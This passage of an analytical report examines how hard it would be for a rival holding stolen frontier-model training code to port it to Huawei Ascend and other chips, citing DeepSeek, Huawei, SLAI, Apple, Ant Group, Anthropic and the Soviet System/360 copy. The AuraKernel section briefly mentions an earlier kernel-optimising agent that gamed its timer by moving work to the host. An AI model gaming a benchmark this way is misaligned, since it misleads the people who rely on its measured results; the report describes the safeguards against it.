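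Even at 30 percent MFU, these Ascend chips each processed far fewer tokens than DeepSeek's H800s. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 240 per chip. Training DeepSeek-V3, which has nearly as many active parameters, processed about 1,540 per chip. V3 ran at about 44 percent of the H800's BF16 peak, so better utilisation explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of four comes from the slower Ascend chip, though the two companies may also count FLOPs differently. The chip was apparently the 910B, since the team built its simulator for that model.

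### Pangu Pro MoE

*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a smaller model for which Huawei changed the router itself. The model has 72 billion parameters, of which 16.5 billion are active, and Huawei trained it on 13 trillion tokens using about 4,000 Ascend chips. That comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 40 percent of the compute used to pretrain V3.

An ordinary router can send most of a batch to experts on a few chips while the other chips wait. In a simulation with 64 experts on eight chips and a batch of 16 tokens, some imbalance was almost certain. Pangu Pro MoE divides its 64 experts into eight groups, usually one group per chip, and always picks the best expert in each group for each token. Every chip therefore receives the same number of tokens.

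The drawback of Huawei's rule is that a token whose two best experts are in the same group can use only one of them. DeepSeek made a similar tradeoff when it limited V3's tokens to four nodes, but the two rules produce different models. A rival with a stolen checkpoint could not switch to Huawei's rule without retraining, because the experts learned to work in other combinations.

In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that this model's parameters were too similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B for Huawei to have trained the model from scratch. Huawei denied copying Qwen. If the claim were true, the model would be weaker evidence that a team can carry out a full pretraining run on Ascend.

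### DeepSeek's failed attempt with R2

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It returned to Nvidia's chips for training and continued to work with Huawei on inference.

The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and gave only general reasons. People in the industry told it that Chinese chips were unstable and had slower links between chips and weaker software. Any of these problems could stop a long run, but the report does not show which one did, or whether the code crashed, produced a poor model or ran too slowly to be worth continuing.

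Huawei had published its account of Pangu Ultra MoE a few months earlier, so it was evidently possible to train a very large model on Ascend by then. This is compatible with DeepSeek's difficulties. Huawei picked a model that suited its chips and could spend months on the system around it, whereas DeepSeek's existing recipe relied on FP8 arithmetic, which Ascend chips of that time lacked, and on communication code written for the H800's links. DeepSeek also had Nvidia chips to return to, and may have done so to avoid further delay. A rival without that alternative might have persisted longer.

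This is the most discouraging documented case for a rival hoping to reuse stolen training code. DeepSeek had difficulty even though its engineers had written the code, could rerun any experiment on the original hardware for comparison, and had the chip's designers on site.

### DeepSeek-V4: inference and a part of training

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei supported the models on its Ascend chips. This kind of support covers only inference, which means that Ascend systems can load the finished weights and generate text. Many reports of a model "running on Ascend" refer only to inference.

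Huawei also claims that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models. *DeepSeek-V4* gives 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion pretraining tokens for V4-Flash, and 49 billion and 33 trillion for V4-Pro. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, V4-Flash needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and V4-Pro about 9.7 × 10²⁴. V4-Flash therefore accounted for about a fifth of the two models' combined pretraining compute, and Huawei claims only part of that model's training.

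The part of training that Huawei says ran on Ascend could also have come after pretraining, when the work is easier to divide. At that stage, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Each specialist is trained in a separate run that is much shorter than pretraining. A laboratory could move one of these runs to Ascend, compare the result with a version trained on Nvidia chips, and discard it if something went wrong. Huawei's claim therefore does not establish that DeepSeek has pretrained a frontier model on Ascend.

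### Post-training V4-Pro at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute

Engineers who did not design the model carried out the most informative port. In July 2026, three months after V4's release, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published *SLAI T-Rex*, which describes how it trained V4-Pro further on Ascend 910C chips in a CloudMatrix384 system. The team had DeepSeek's published weights and description of the model, so its position was closer to a rival's than DeepSeek's or Huawei's was. The team measured its own results, including the rise in MFU from 11.67 to 34.22 percent.

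The paper describes the starting point only as the open-source recipe. The team trained with two public software packages, MindSpeed and TorchTitan-NPU (the Ascend version of PyTorch's TorchTitan), so the recipe was probably a published configuration for one of them. The recipe could already run the whole model, so the 11.67 percent is a fair estimate of what a competent user gets from public software before tuning it.

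To find out where the time went, the team recorded every operation on a sample of chips.

| Activity | Share of device time |
|---|---|
| Combining results across chips (tensor and data parallelism) | 25.2% |
| Passing data between pipeline stages | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 7.6% |
| Other communication | 0.2% |
| Computation | 47.8% |

Expert-parallel communication took only a small share of the time here, whereas in V3's training on H800s it took about as long as computation. The fast network inside a CloudMatrix384 has ample bandwidth for it. Much of the time between pipeline stages was spent waiting, because uneven workloads left some stages with no data to receive from their neighbours.

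This changes which of DeepSeek's techniques are worth copying. The team considered DualPipeV, a variant of DeepSeek's schedule for hiding the delay from expert traffic, but rejected it because that delay was already small and DualPipeV would have nearly doubled the memory needed for parameters and gradients. Training already used up to 54.6 of the 64 gigabytes on each device. The engineers instead chose an older schedule from Megatron-LM, which reduces the time devices spend waiting by giving each one several small groups of layers. A rival who faithfully ported DualPipe from stolen code would have put effort into solving a minor problem.

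Matrix multiplications took only a third of the computing time. Huawei's libraries handle them well, and the Cube cores were busy for about 85 to 95 percent of the time these operations ran. The other two thirds of the computing time went to the attention method that DeepSeek had invented for V4 and to well over a hundred thousand small operations. The backward pass of attention alone took 17 percent of computing time, but the chip's arithmetic units were active for less than a tenth of its run because it had to collect scattered data and work out where to find them.

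### Parallelism, memory and the host processor

V4-Pro is so large that a plain parallelism plan has to split its matrices among about four devices to fit them in memory, and every split adds communication between devices. The team instead split the attention matrices between two devices and kept each expert whole. This reduced communication and left larger matrices, which the Cube cores multiply more efficiently.

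The engineers then filled some of the remaining idle time with the calculation for V4's shared expert, which processes every token and does not depend on the router. This calculation runs before the chips exchange tokens, while each chip determines how many it will send to every expert. The device would normally stand idle during this step.

The team moved the optimiser's data into the host's memory. Transferring data between the host and the chip would normally slow the update, so they split it into chunks. While the chip updates one chunk, it fetches the next and returns the previous one. The move freed memory on the chip for more activations, so the code recomputes fewer of them in the backward pass.

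All of these changes affect how work is arranged, and they would suit other large MoE models on the same system. An engineer could make most of them without writing a matrix kernel.

### Merging small operations

V4's code contains several short formulas that PyTorch expands into long sequences of operations on an Ascend chip. For example, DeepSeek limited the values in the expert layers to prevent loss spikes. In the backward pass, this limit became a series of conversions, comparisons, selections and copies, each of which accessed main memory separately. The team replaced them with one kernel that does the whole calculation on the chip.

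Rotary embedding marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. The original code treats each pair as a complex number, a data type that Ascend chips don't support. The new Ascend kernel does the same rotation with ordinary multiplications and additions. It also stores the sines and cosines, which never change, instead of preparing them again at every step as the original code did.

A third problem was in V4's hyper-connections, which replace the usual shortcuts between layers. Near the start of this part, the Python code called `x.float()` to convert its input from BF16 to FP32. This doubled the amount of data in a long series of operations whose speed depended almost entirely on moving data. The team kept FP32 for the sums that needed it and used BF16 elsewhere, which removed about 0.4 seconds of conversions from the profiled step.

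| Operation | Before (s) | After (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited activation, forward | 1.48 | 0.17 | 8.9× |
| Limited activation, backward | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.3× |
| Rotary embedding, forward | 1.42 | 0.61 | 2.3× |
| Rotary embedding, backward | 1.60 | 0.45 | 3.5× |
| Hyper-connections, input side, forward | 1.29 | 0.43 | 3.0× |
| Hyper-connections, input side, backward | 1.91 | 1.02 | 1.9× |
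| Hyper-connections, output side, forward | 1.71 | 0.62 | 2.7× |

The total time for these operations fell from 10.2 seconds to 3.5, which saved about 17 percent of the computing time in the profile. None of them is a well-known or difficult algorithm. A rival would find such chains of operations only by profiling the ported code, because each operation works correctly and few look slow on their own.

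Some kernels already existed in Triton, the portable language, and the team rewrote four of them in Ascend C. Rewriting a normalisation kernel cut its running time from 2,307 microseconds to 309. The Triton version split the work into 4,096 blocks, while the Ascend C version used 48 and processed several rows in each. The Triton kernel needed no porting and gave correct results, but it ran at about an eighth of the speed of the Ascend C version on the same chip.

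### AuraKernel

For the harder kernels, the institute built an AI agent called AuraKernel. It takes a working kernel and tries to speed it up on real Ascend chips, using the matrix sizes that occur in V4-Pro's training.

The agent first receives a good tile size from a mathematical solver. The solver estimates how long a kernel would spend on each stage of its work. Because the stages overlap, the slowest one sets the pace:

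time ≈ max(loading from main memory, filling the Cube's buffers, multiplying, writing results, control)

The solver searches for the tile sizes that minimize this maximum within each buffer's limits. On ordinary matrix multiplications, better tile sizes alone cut running time by 6.55 percent. The agent also uses the estimate to identify which stage limits the kernel, so it does not waste attempts on the others.

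The agent then repeatedly changes, tests and times the kernel, but it cannot edit the accuracy test. The system accepts a change only if it makes the kernel at least 2 percent faster, which excludes random variation. The agent keeps a tree of ideas it has tried and returns to an earlier version when a branch fails. Successful changes become short records it can consult when working on other kernels. The team found that a fixed library of advice, which helps similar agents on Nvidia chips, could narrow the search too much on Ascend.

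The rules also close the kind of loophole that Sakana AI's agent exploited. They forbid moving part of the calculation to the host, where the timer wouldn't measure it, and replacing the kernel with one in another language when the task doesn't allow that.

The key to speeding up V4's attention was that neighbouring tokens look up almost the same data. The old kernel fetched that data separately for each token, while the new one handles several tokens together and reads the shared data once. The backward pass time fell from 32.9 to 26.5 milliseconds in one setting and from 24.3 to 20.1 in another. In a separate campaign, the agent sped up 14 Triton kernels by a factor of 2.06 on average. One normalisation kernel became 11.9 times as fast after the agent replaced a loop that handled attention heads one by one.

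The attention result is the more important of the two, but a speed-up of 1.24 on an operation that takes 17 percent of computing time cuts computing time by only about 3 percent. With the merged operations included, the saving is about a fifth. That saving cannot explain a threefold rise in MFU, so much of the gain must have come from less communication, waiting and recomputation. A rival with limited staff should therefore work on the parallelism plan and the profile before the attention kernel.

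### What post-training leaves untested

The institute used this system to train V4-Pro to turn written business problems into mathematical optimisation programs. The model's average score on four tests of this skill rose from 70.2 to 77.3 percent, which is good evidence that the gradients were sound. Its knowledge of Chinese changed little, and its mathematics improved.

But the run started from finished weights, and most pretraining problems take longer to appear. The team's published stability test used the smaller V4-Flash on 128 chips. It ran for 800 steps without producing invalid numbers. Each step processed 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most 0.84 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained the same model on 32 trillion, about 38,000 times as many. A very small error in each update would do little harm over 800 steps but could ruin a full pretraining run. Starting from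 finished weights also skips the early phase in which the router learns to use all the model's experts.

The paper's MFU figures also don't show how often a cluster of thousands of 910Cs would stop, and stability was one of the weaknesses the Financial Times heard about.

### Zhipu, iFlytek and plans for DeepSeek V5

Other Chinese companies say they have trained on Ascend, but give less technical detail. In January 2026, Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator of about 16 billion parameters, and said it had used only Ascend chips and Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. A dense model of that size needs less memory than V4-Pro and doesn't have to send data between chips to reach different experts. Moving to MindSpore is also a different kind of port, because engineers have to rewrite a PyTorch model in another framework. In return, they get software that Huawei designed for its chips from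 the start.

iFlytek, a speech and language company, has trained its Spark models on Huawei hardware for several years. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019, so it had a strong reason to begin early. The company said in 2025 that the Ascend 910B had first reached only about 20 percent of the efficiency of Nvidia's chips in training reasoning models, and that joint work with Huawei had raised this to nearly 80 percent. Outsiders cannot check these figures, and "efficiency" could mean several things. They do agree with the other cases in one respect, which is that a large improvement came on hardware the company already had.

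In November 2026, press reports said that DeepSeek was planning its next major model, V5, for the Ascend 950. DeepSeek had also planned R2 for Ascend, so the plan alone proves little, but conditions have changed. The 950 supports FP8, so DeepSeek could keep using that number format. DeepSeek also published its own Ascend libraries in September 2026 and has since served a model to customers on the new chips. A complete pretraining run of V5 on Ascend would settle questions that the earlier cases leave open.

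### Software faults, hardware limits and the labour involved

The cases allow a rough division between problems that engineers can remove and limits they can only work around.

| Problem | Cause | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| Long chains of small operations | Software | Merged them into single kernels |
| Slow attention designed for another chip | Mostly software | Reorganised the memory access |
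| Accelerators waiting for the host | Mostly software | Changed the order of work |
| Uneven pipeline stages | Software | Divided the layers more finely |
| 64 gigabytes per device | Hardware | Moved optimiser data to the host |
| No FP8 on the 910B and 910C | Hardware | Trained in 16-bit formats |
| Slow links between nodes of older systems | Hardware | Sent data across them once and redistributed it |
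| DeepSeek's failed R2 run | Unknown | Returned to Nvidia for training |

Good software raised the 910C from about a fifth of the useful speed of the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 to nearly two-thirds. With a peak of 800 trillion FLOPs per second, a 910C delivers about 93 trillion at the baseline MFU of 11.67 percent and 274 trillion at 34.22 percent, compared with 432 trillion for each H800. Matching the H800s would still take about 1.6 times as many 910Cs. These ratios are approximate because the models and the counting methods differ.

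Few sources report how much labour a port takes. *SLAI T-Rex* names 65 people and appeared about three months after V4. If all of them had worked on it full time from the day V4 was released, the total would be about 16 person-years. The port itself probably took much less, because many of them prepared data and tested the model's skills. Even 16 person-years would be a modest effort for a state or a large company. But in 2025 DeepSeek had excellent staff and direct help from Huawei, and after several months it still lacked a successful run.

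Timing explains some of the contrast. A team that began in 2026 could build on MindSpeed's support for large MoE models, Huawei's published methods and AI agents that write kernels. A rival starting now could also use all of these without stealing anything. Theft would add the recipe and the tests. Keeping an unfamiliar pretraining run correct for months on thousands of Ascend chips would then be the rival's hardest remaining task, and it is the least documented in the published ports.

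## Organisations that train on several kinds of chip

The teams that moved to Ascend each adapted code written for one vendor's chips to run on another's. A few organisations instead keep one codebase working on several kinds of chip for years. A thief who copied such a codebase would get code that its owners had already partly ported.

### Training and serving on different chips

Many announcements about new chips, such as DeepSeek-V4's launch support on Ascend, concern only serving. They are therefore weak evidence that a company's training code also works on those chips.

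Anthropic makes the broadest claim about training. It trains and deploys its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and describes Amazon as its primary training partner, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic partners with Google and Broadcom for 3.5GW AI compute expansion* (2026). In October 2026, it told investors that it also uses AMD GPUs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own software assigns work to the different chips and took years to build. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic does not publish how much of its training runs on each kind of chip.

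Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, report that Anthropic uses Trainium chips to serve customers and to generate answers for reinforcement learning. The second use is part of training but resembles serving. Chen and Patel consider Trainium to have historically been a poor fit for research training, because researchers keep changing the model's design and need software that supports many different operations.

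Apple and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, have published technical accounts of training on several kinds of chip. Meta and OpenAI have confirmed less. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, each has committed to six gigawatts of AMD chips, and OpenAI serves some models on Cerebras chips. 鲍's *Anthropic自研芯片落子* reports that OpenAI has also designed an inference chip with Broadcom and that Meta is developing its own accelerator. Meta's production use of TPUs is for serving. In these announcements, neither company claims to train its main models on anything but Nvidia chips.

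### How one codebase supports several chips

*AXLearn* (Lee, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes a training framework that Apple built to avoid depending on a single chip supplier. The framework runs on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium2. Engineers build a model from modules, such as attention and feed-forward layers, and the model definition does not depend on any particular chip or parallelism plan.

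The settings for each chip are in separate "mesh rules", which change the configuration when an engineer selects that chip. For example, a rule of about ten lines prepares a model for Google's TPU v5e. It spreads the weights over the chips in each slice, gives every slice its own copy of the model, moves some activations to the host's memory and turns on training with 8-bit integers. XLA then compiles the program. Engineers can compile it on an ordinary computer first to check that the model fits in memory.

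AXLearn automatically chooses a fast attention kernel for the chip. Like Google's MaxText, it uses a cuDNN kernel on GPUs and a Pallas kernel on TPUs. It also has a Pallas kernel for GPU cases that cuDNN does not support, and a kernel from Amazon's toolkit for Trainium. Engineers who invent a new form of attention may have to write and tune a separate kernel for each chip.

Apple also learned that testing individual layers was not enough, because a change made for one experiment could alter the settings of another without anyone noticing. It now stores the full settings of important training runs as readable text alongside the code, so that any change shows up as a difference the responsible engineers must review. These "golden configuration" tests catch accidental changes to the settings, but not numerical differences between chips.

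### The measured cost of portability

Lee and colleagues estimated how many lines of existing code engineers would have to change to add a feature to a codebase with 20 model variants and 10 attention variants. The counts exclude the code for the feature itself.

| Framework | Adding rotary position embedding | Adding mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| AXLearn | 0 | 0 |
| Megatron-LM | 400 | 20 |
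| MaxText | 200 | 300 |
| TorchTitan | 240 | 400 |
| DeepSpeed | 320 | 4,000 |

In AXLearn, a script of about ten lines finds every feed-forward layer in a model's configuration and replaces it with an expert layer. Apple has used this script in more than 1,000 experiments. Both figures are Apple's own estimates, and they concern adding a model feature, not support for a new chip. But AXLearn's separation of modules from the models that use them also helps with porting, because an engineer can replace one module without searching through every model.

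Lee and colleagues also measured MFU on four kinds of chip and compared AXLearn with other frameworks on the same hardware.

| Model | Chips | AXLearn | Best other framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (dense) | 512 H100s | 40.0% | 47.2% (Megatron-LM) |
| Llama 2 70B (dense) | 512 TPU v5ps | 68.0% | 64.4% (MaxText) |
| Llama 2 70B (dense) | 1,024 Trainium2s | 25.0% | None supported the chip |
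| Qwen 3 30B-A3B (MoE) | 512 TPU v5ps | 31.6% | 31.3% (MaxText) |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B (MoE) | 512 B200s | 19.2% | 20.2% (Megatron-LM) |

On H100s, AXLearn processed about 15 percent fewer tokens per second on the 70-billion-parameter model than Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a loss Apple accepts in return for portability. Officially supported code can still be slow. Each Trainium2 processed about half as many tokens per second as a TPU v5p, although the MFU figures imply that the Trainium2's peak speed is about 1.4 times as high. Apple ran its large-scale tests on TPUs, using a 150-billion-parameter production model on up to 32,768 chips.

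### Ant Group's training on mixed chips

Ant Group used several kinds of chip because the most powerful ones were scarce. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company pretrained Ling-Plus on 9 trillion tokens. Ling-Plus is a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters, of which 28.8 billion are active. The company trained it on five kinds of accelerator, which the paper lists from most to least available without naming them.

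| Device | Peak speed (trillion FLOPs/s) | Memory (GB) | Price per hour (yuan) | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | No |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | No |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | No |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | Yes |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | Yes |

Device D's figures match those of Nvidia's H100 and H800, and device C's match those of the A100. Device A's figures are close to those of one die of an Ascend 910C, so it may be a Huawei chip.

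Ant estimates that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million on lower-specification hardware, a saving of 20 percent. If the cheaper hardware was device A, then at these prices the training would have taken about 231,000 chip-hours on D, at an MFU of about 21 percent, and 726,000 on A, at about 18 percent. The saving would therefore have come from the lower price of A's computing power. Over all 9 trillion tokens, it would be at most 11.4 million yuan, or about 1.6 million dollars, before paying the engineers who made the code work on both chips.

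Getting the same training results on both chips was difficult. Before moving the large run, the team checked that basic operations and communication gave consistent results on each platform. After the move, the loss still developed differently on the two chips. The engineers then compared larger parts of the software, including attention, the feed-forward layers and the router, until the whole forward pass matched. They found differences in tensor parallelism and in the auxiliary loss, a penalty commonly used to balance the load across experts. They also corrected errors in some communication operations.

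Once the forward pass agreed, the team could trace the remaining errors in the backward pass, particularly in the router's gradients. Zeng and colleagues warn that such errors can look negligible in a test of one operation but add up over a long training run. The team had to remove every difference it could find to identify the cause of those that remained.

In the final comparison, Ling-Plus scored 82.3 percent on device A and 82.5 percent on device D on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The largest gap was on AIME, where the scores were 33.3 and 26.7 percent, a difference of two problems out of 30. The paper is ambiguous about whether the model was trained on each device or only run on each after training, so the repaired loss curve is clearer evidence that the port worked.

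Ant's method depends on a trusted version to compare with. A rival could get one by running the stolen code on a few chips of the type the original laboratory used, even if it had to do the full training on another type. It could then compare the two platforms layer by layer, as Ant did, without needing the laboratory's old logs.

### Three faults in Anthropic's serving systems

Keeping code correct on several platforms takes continuing work. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September of that year. Two came from software for one kind of chip, though the faults affected serving rather than training.

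| Fault | Where it occurred | Began | First fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Mainly Anthropic's own service | 5 August | 4 September |
| Unsuitable tokens got high probabilities | TPU servers | 25 August | 2 September |
| The most probable token could disappear | TPU servers | 25–26 August | 4 September |

The first fault, which was unrelated to chip differences, sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. It initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, but a routine load-balancing change raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour. In the second fault, a wrong setting on the TPU servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

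Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. The overlapping faults produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the reports did not point to a single cause. The company's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

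The third fault was the hardest to understand. Its history began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token even though it was supposed to choose it. They added a workaround without finding the underlying cause.

Part of the cause was a difference in precision. Claude's code calculated probabilities in BF16, but the XLA compiler converted some operations to FP32 because the TPU's vector unit works in that format. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.3999. FP32 stores them as different values, but BF16 rounds both to about 0.4004. Two operations that should select the same most probable token can then select different ones, and the code may discard the most probable one.

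In August 2025, the engineers rewrote this part of the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results.

The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A small test program gave correct results on a CPU, so the code itself looked sound. Anthropic withdrew the change from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower, and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

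A thief who copied the code before August would have received the workaround without the explanation, which Anthropic's own engineers did not yet have. Someone tidying the stolen code could have removed the workaround and caused the same fault.

### Code that is already ported, and the staff who maintain it

A rival that stole Anthropic's training code would probably find versions of it for Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. If the rival had enough of any one of these chips, it would have few kernels to port. Hardware dependence therefore protects a laboratory that writes code for several kinds of chip less than one that writes for only one.

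A rival with Ascend chips would gain less because it would still have to write kernels for them. But it would start with a model definition already separated from chip-specific code, and with several versions of important operations that should give the same results. It could legally copy much of this structure anyway, since AXLearn is open source.

A rival that stole the code would not get the people who keep it working on each kind of chip. Lee and colleagues point out that peak speed on each kind requires specialised kernels, expert staff and continued maintenance as the hardware changes. Apple also needed close help from Google, Amazon and Nvidia to diagnose many failures on rented clusters, and a thief could hardly show stolen code to those companies. In Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, the analyst Patrick Moorhead argues that only the biggest AI companies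 have the resources to switch between chips, and that switching is hardest for training.

AI agents may reduce the number of people needed. Anthropic told investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview wrote or ported almost all the kernels needed to run one of its models on AMD's MI355X, in about three days and with almost no human help. Bringing up a new chip had previously taken dozens of engineers six to twelve months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*. In August 2025, an agent built by AMD's researchers produced correct versions of only 19 of 30 expert-written kernels.

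The three-day claim comes from a company that was about to sell shares, and it covers only prompt processing, not training. The AMD work also started from a model that already ran on three other kinds of chip, so there were working versions to check against. A thief would get those versions with the code, but a thief without access to a model as capable as Mythos might have to use a weaker agent to port it.

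## Building hardware to fit the code: the Soviet copy of IBM System/360 and CUDA-compatible chips

A rival can also leave the code unchanged and build or buy hardware that runs it. The Soviet Union and its East European allies tried this on a large scale from the late 1960s, developing a family of computers with the instruction set of IBM's System/360 so that they could use IBM's software. The family was called ES EVM (Unified System of Electronic Computers) or Ryad ("series").

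### Soviet computing in the 1960s

In 1967, the Soviet Union had 1,470 computers in operation and the United States had more than 40,000, according to Bodrova and Kalinov's *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation*, a history based on declassified party archives. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, reported that Soviet industry built one twenty-second as many computers as American industry, with one sixty-fifth of the computing power.

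The Soviet machines also could not share programs. More than 30 plants made computers or parts for them, without common standards. The BESM-6, the most advanced Soviet design, stored characters in six bits, while the widely used Minsk-32 used seven. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) reports that users modified their machines so freely that even two computers of the same model could be incompatible. Customers had to write much of their own software. In September 1969, Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who chaired the state commission on computing, told officials that the whole Soviet stock of software matched what the United States had in about 1960.

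### Why a compatible machine could run IBM's software

IBM announced System/360 in 1964 as a range of computers, from small to very large, that could run the same programs. Programs depended on the instruction set (the list of operations a machine accepts and the result each must give), not on the circuits that produced the result. Most models carried out each instruction through a microprogram, a stored sequence of smaller steps written for that model's circuits.

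The Soviet machines worked the same way. The small ES-1020 handled 8 bits at a time, so it needed four passes to add two 32-bit numbers, while the ES-1030 handled 32 bits at a time and needed only one. The same program instruction produced the same sum on both machines, but at different speeds.

Anyone who built a machine that gave the right result for every instruction could therefore, in principle, load IBM's operating system and applications unchanged. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who designed the ES-1020 and later led the whole programme, notes in his *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* (Russian Virtual Computer Museum) that patents protected particular implementations of such an architecture but not the architecture itself.

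### The decision and the alternatives

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1966 | The state plan calls for a design for a family of compatible computers |
| 27 January 1967 | Dorodnitsyn's commission recommends the System/360 architecture |
| 30 December 1967 | A government decree orders the development of the family |
| January 1969 | Chief designers from the participating countries adopt the architecture |
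| December 1969 | The minister of the radio industry rejects a late proposal to switch to a European design |

Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, gives a much earlier date, saying that a senior Academy official leaked the decision to the journal around 1964. The official may have been describing an intention, since the Soviet participants were still debating other designs in 1969.

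The obvious alternative to copying IBM was to use a domestic design. Bashir Rameev's Ural computers were already a family, but they were only partly compatible with one another, and the fastest ran at about 100,000 operations per second. Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, which had designed the BESM-6, was the first candidate to lead the project. In a 1966 report, the institute expressed doubts about IBM's design and about software compatibility in general, and the ministry gave the work to another design bureau. V.K. Levin, who then led the pilot project, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that most designers still saw a future for their own machines and had little interest in a common one.

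The other option was a European partner. Some officials favoured France, but the talks produced no workable plan. In August and September 1969, Rameev, a deputy chief designer of the new family, proposed switching to British ICL's System 4 and the closely related Siemens 4004. Both companies built these machines under licence from the American firm RCA. Rameev argued that the USSR could get the computers and their technology more easily than IBM's, and that the Europeans were willing to help. Lebedev and Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister who had started the project, supported him.

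The chief designer Sergei Krutovskikh, Przhijalkovskiy and the programmers at the Institute of Applied Mathematics objected. They pointed to the work already done and to IBM's larger body of software, which they expected to obtain despite the American embargo. Rameev and Sulim lost the argument and left the project.

Levin plays down this conflict. He says the candidate systems were so similar that the choice between them mattered little, and that IBM won mainly because its documentation was more complete. The government had considered licences from ICL and Siemens but didn't provide the foreign currency in time. Levin and Przhijalkovskiy both made their careers in the winning project, so their accounts favour it. But they agree that by 1969 the argument was mostly about which foreign design to follow and whether to do so with the owner's help, rather than the choice between copying and originality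 that is usually described.

### What the engineers obtained and what they had to develop again

According to the CIA's 1977 assessment, the Soviet Union secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360 computers in the mid to late 1960s, and East Germany acquired one, or the main parts of one. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concludes that technical documents helped the developers more than the machines did. Much of this documentation was public. Soviet bookshops sold translations of IBM manuals, and Soviet owners of legally exported IBM computers could take part in SHARE, the main group for IBM customers to exchange programs. Przhijalkovskiy, by contrast, remembers a lack of both documentation and working IBM machines.

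Even with this material, the engineers still had to design the hardware. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes the family as effectively a reverse engineering of System/360, but the engineers reproduced what IBM's machines did and mostly not how IBM had built them. Their electronic components were different and ran at different speeds, so IBM's microprograms were practically useless to them, and each Soviet model in the first series needed new ones. The CIA found some evidence that the developers of the ES-1020 had tried to use IBM's microprograms anyway, and suggested that this may have caused the failures of the first machines.

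The ES-1050, a large model, had problems below the instruction set, in its circuits and boards. Its designers chose very fast circuits that ran extremely hot and mounted them on 12-layer boards. American designers rarely used more than four layers for a similar number of such parts, because each added layer made defects more likely. Some machines barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation.

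East Germany's ES-1040 was the most compatible machine in the first series, even though parts of its design were original. East German engineers loaded an unmodified IBM operating system into it, and it ran applications without any problems. In Hungary, attempts to run an IBM program on an ES-1020 failed. In 1977, the CIA thought the East Germans had tried to copy IBM's physical layout and parts, and estimated that reaching production prototypes took at least 7,000 person-years. But its 1980 study, which drew on an examination of one of the machine's circuit boards, found no sign that they had copied the board from a Western one. The study also found that the processor had a combination of features that no single IBM model had.

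### Adapting the operating systems

IBM sold two main operating systems for System/360, DOS/360 and the more powerful OS/360. The Soviet versions, DOS ES and OS ES, had all the major features of the originals and kept the commands and messages in English. Programmers could cope with the English, but some computer operators had to keep a dictionary beside them.

Customers began receiving both systems in 1973. By the end of that year, the developers had produced two versions of each, totalling more than four million instructions. According to the CIA's 1980 study, Western experts judged that adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. Small differences in hardware caused many minor faults. Young programmers found the work tedious, and few people had experience in assembling and testing large software systems, a skill they could not learn from manuals.

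In 1977, most IBM applications still had to be changed before they would run on Soviet-built machines, because the operating system was not an exact duplicate. Many programs also needed more memory or disk space than the machines had, and others were written for the way American companies did business. A perfect copy of the instruction set would not have solved these problems.

### Delivery, quality and the gap with IBM

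The Soviet Union planned to start series production of its System/360 copy in 1970 but did not begin until late 1972. A senior planning official had suggested that 12,000 to 15,000 machines would be available in 1971–75. The CIA estimated the actual output of the USSR and Eastern Europe at about 1,700, more than half of it in the last year. The machines also fell short of their specifications.

| Model | Designed in | Development completed | Speed, planned / actual (thousand operations per second) | Memory, planned / typical (KB) |
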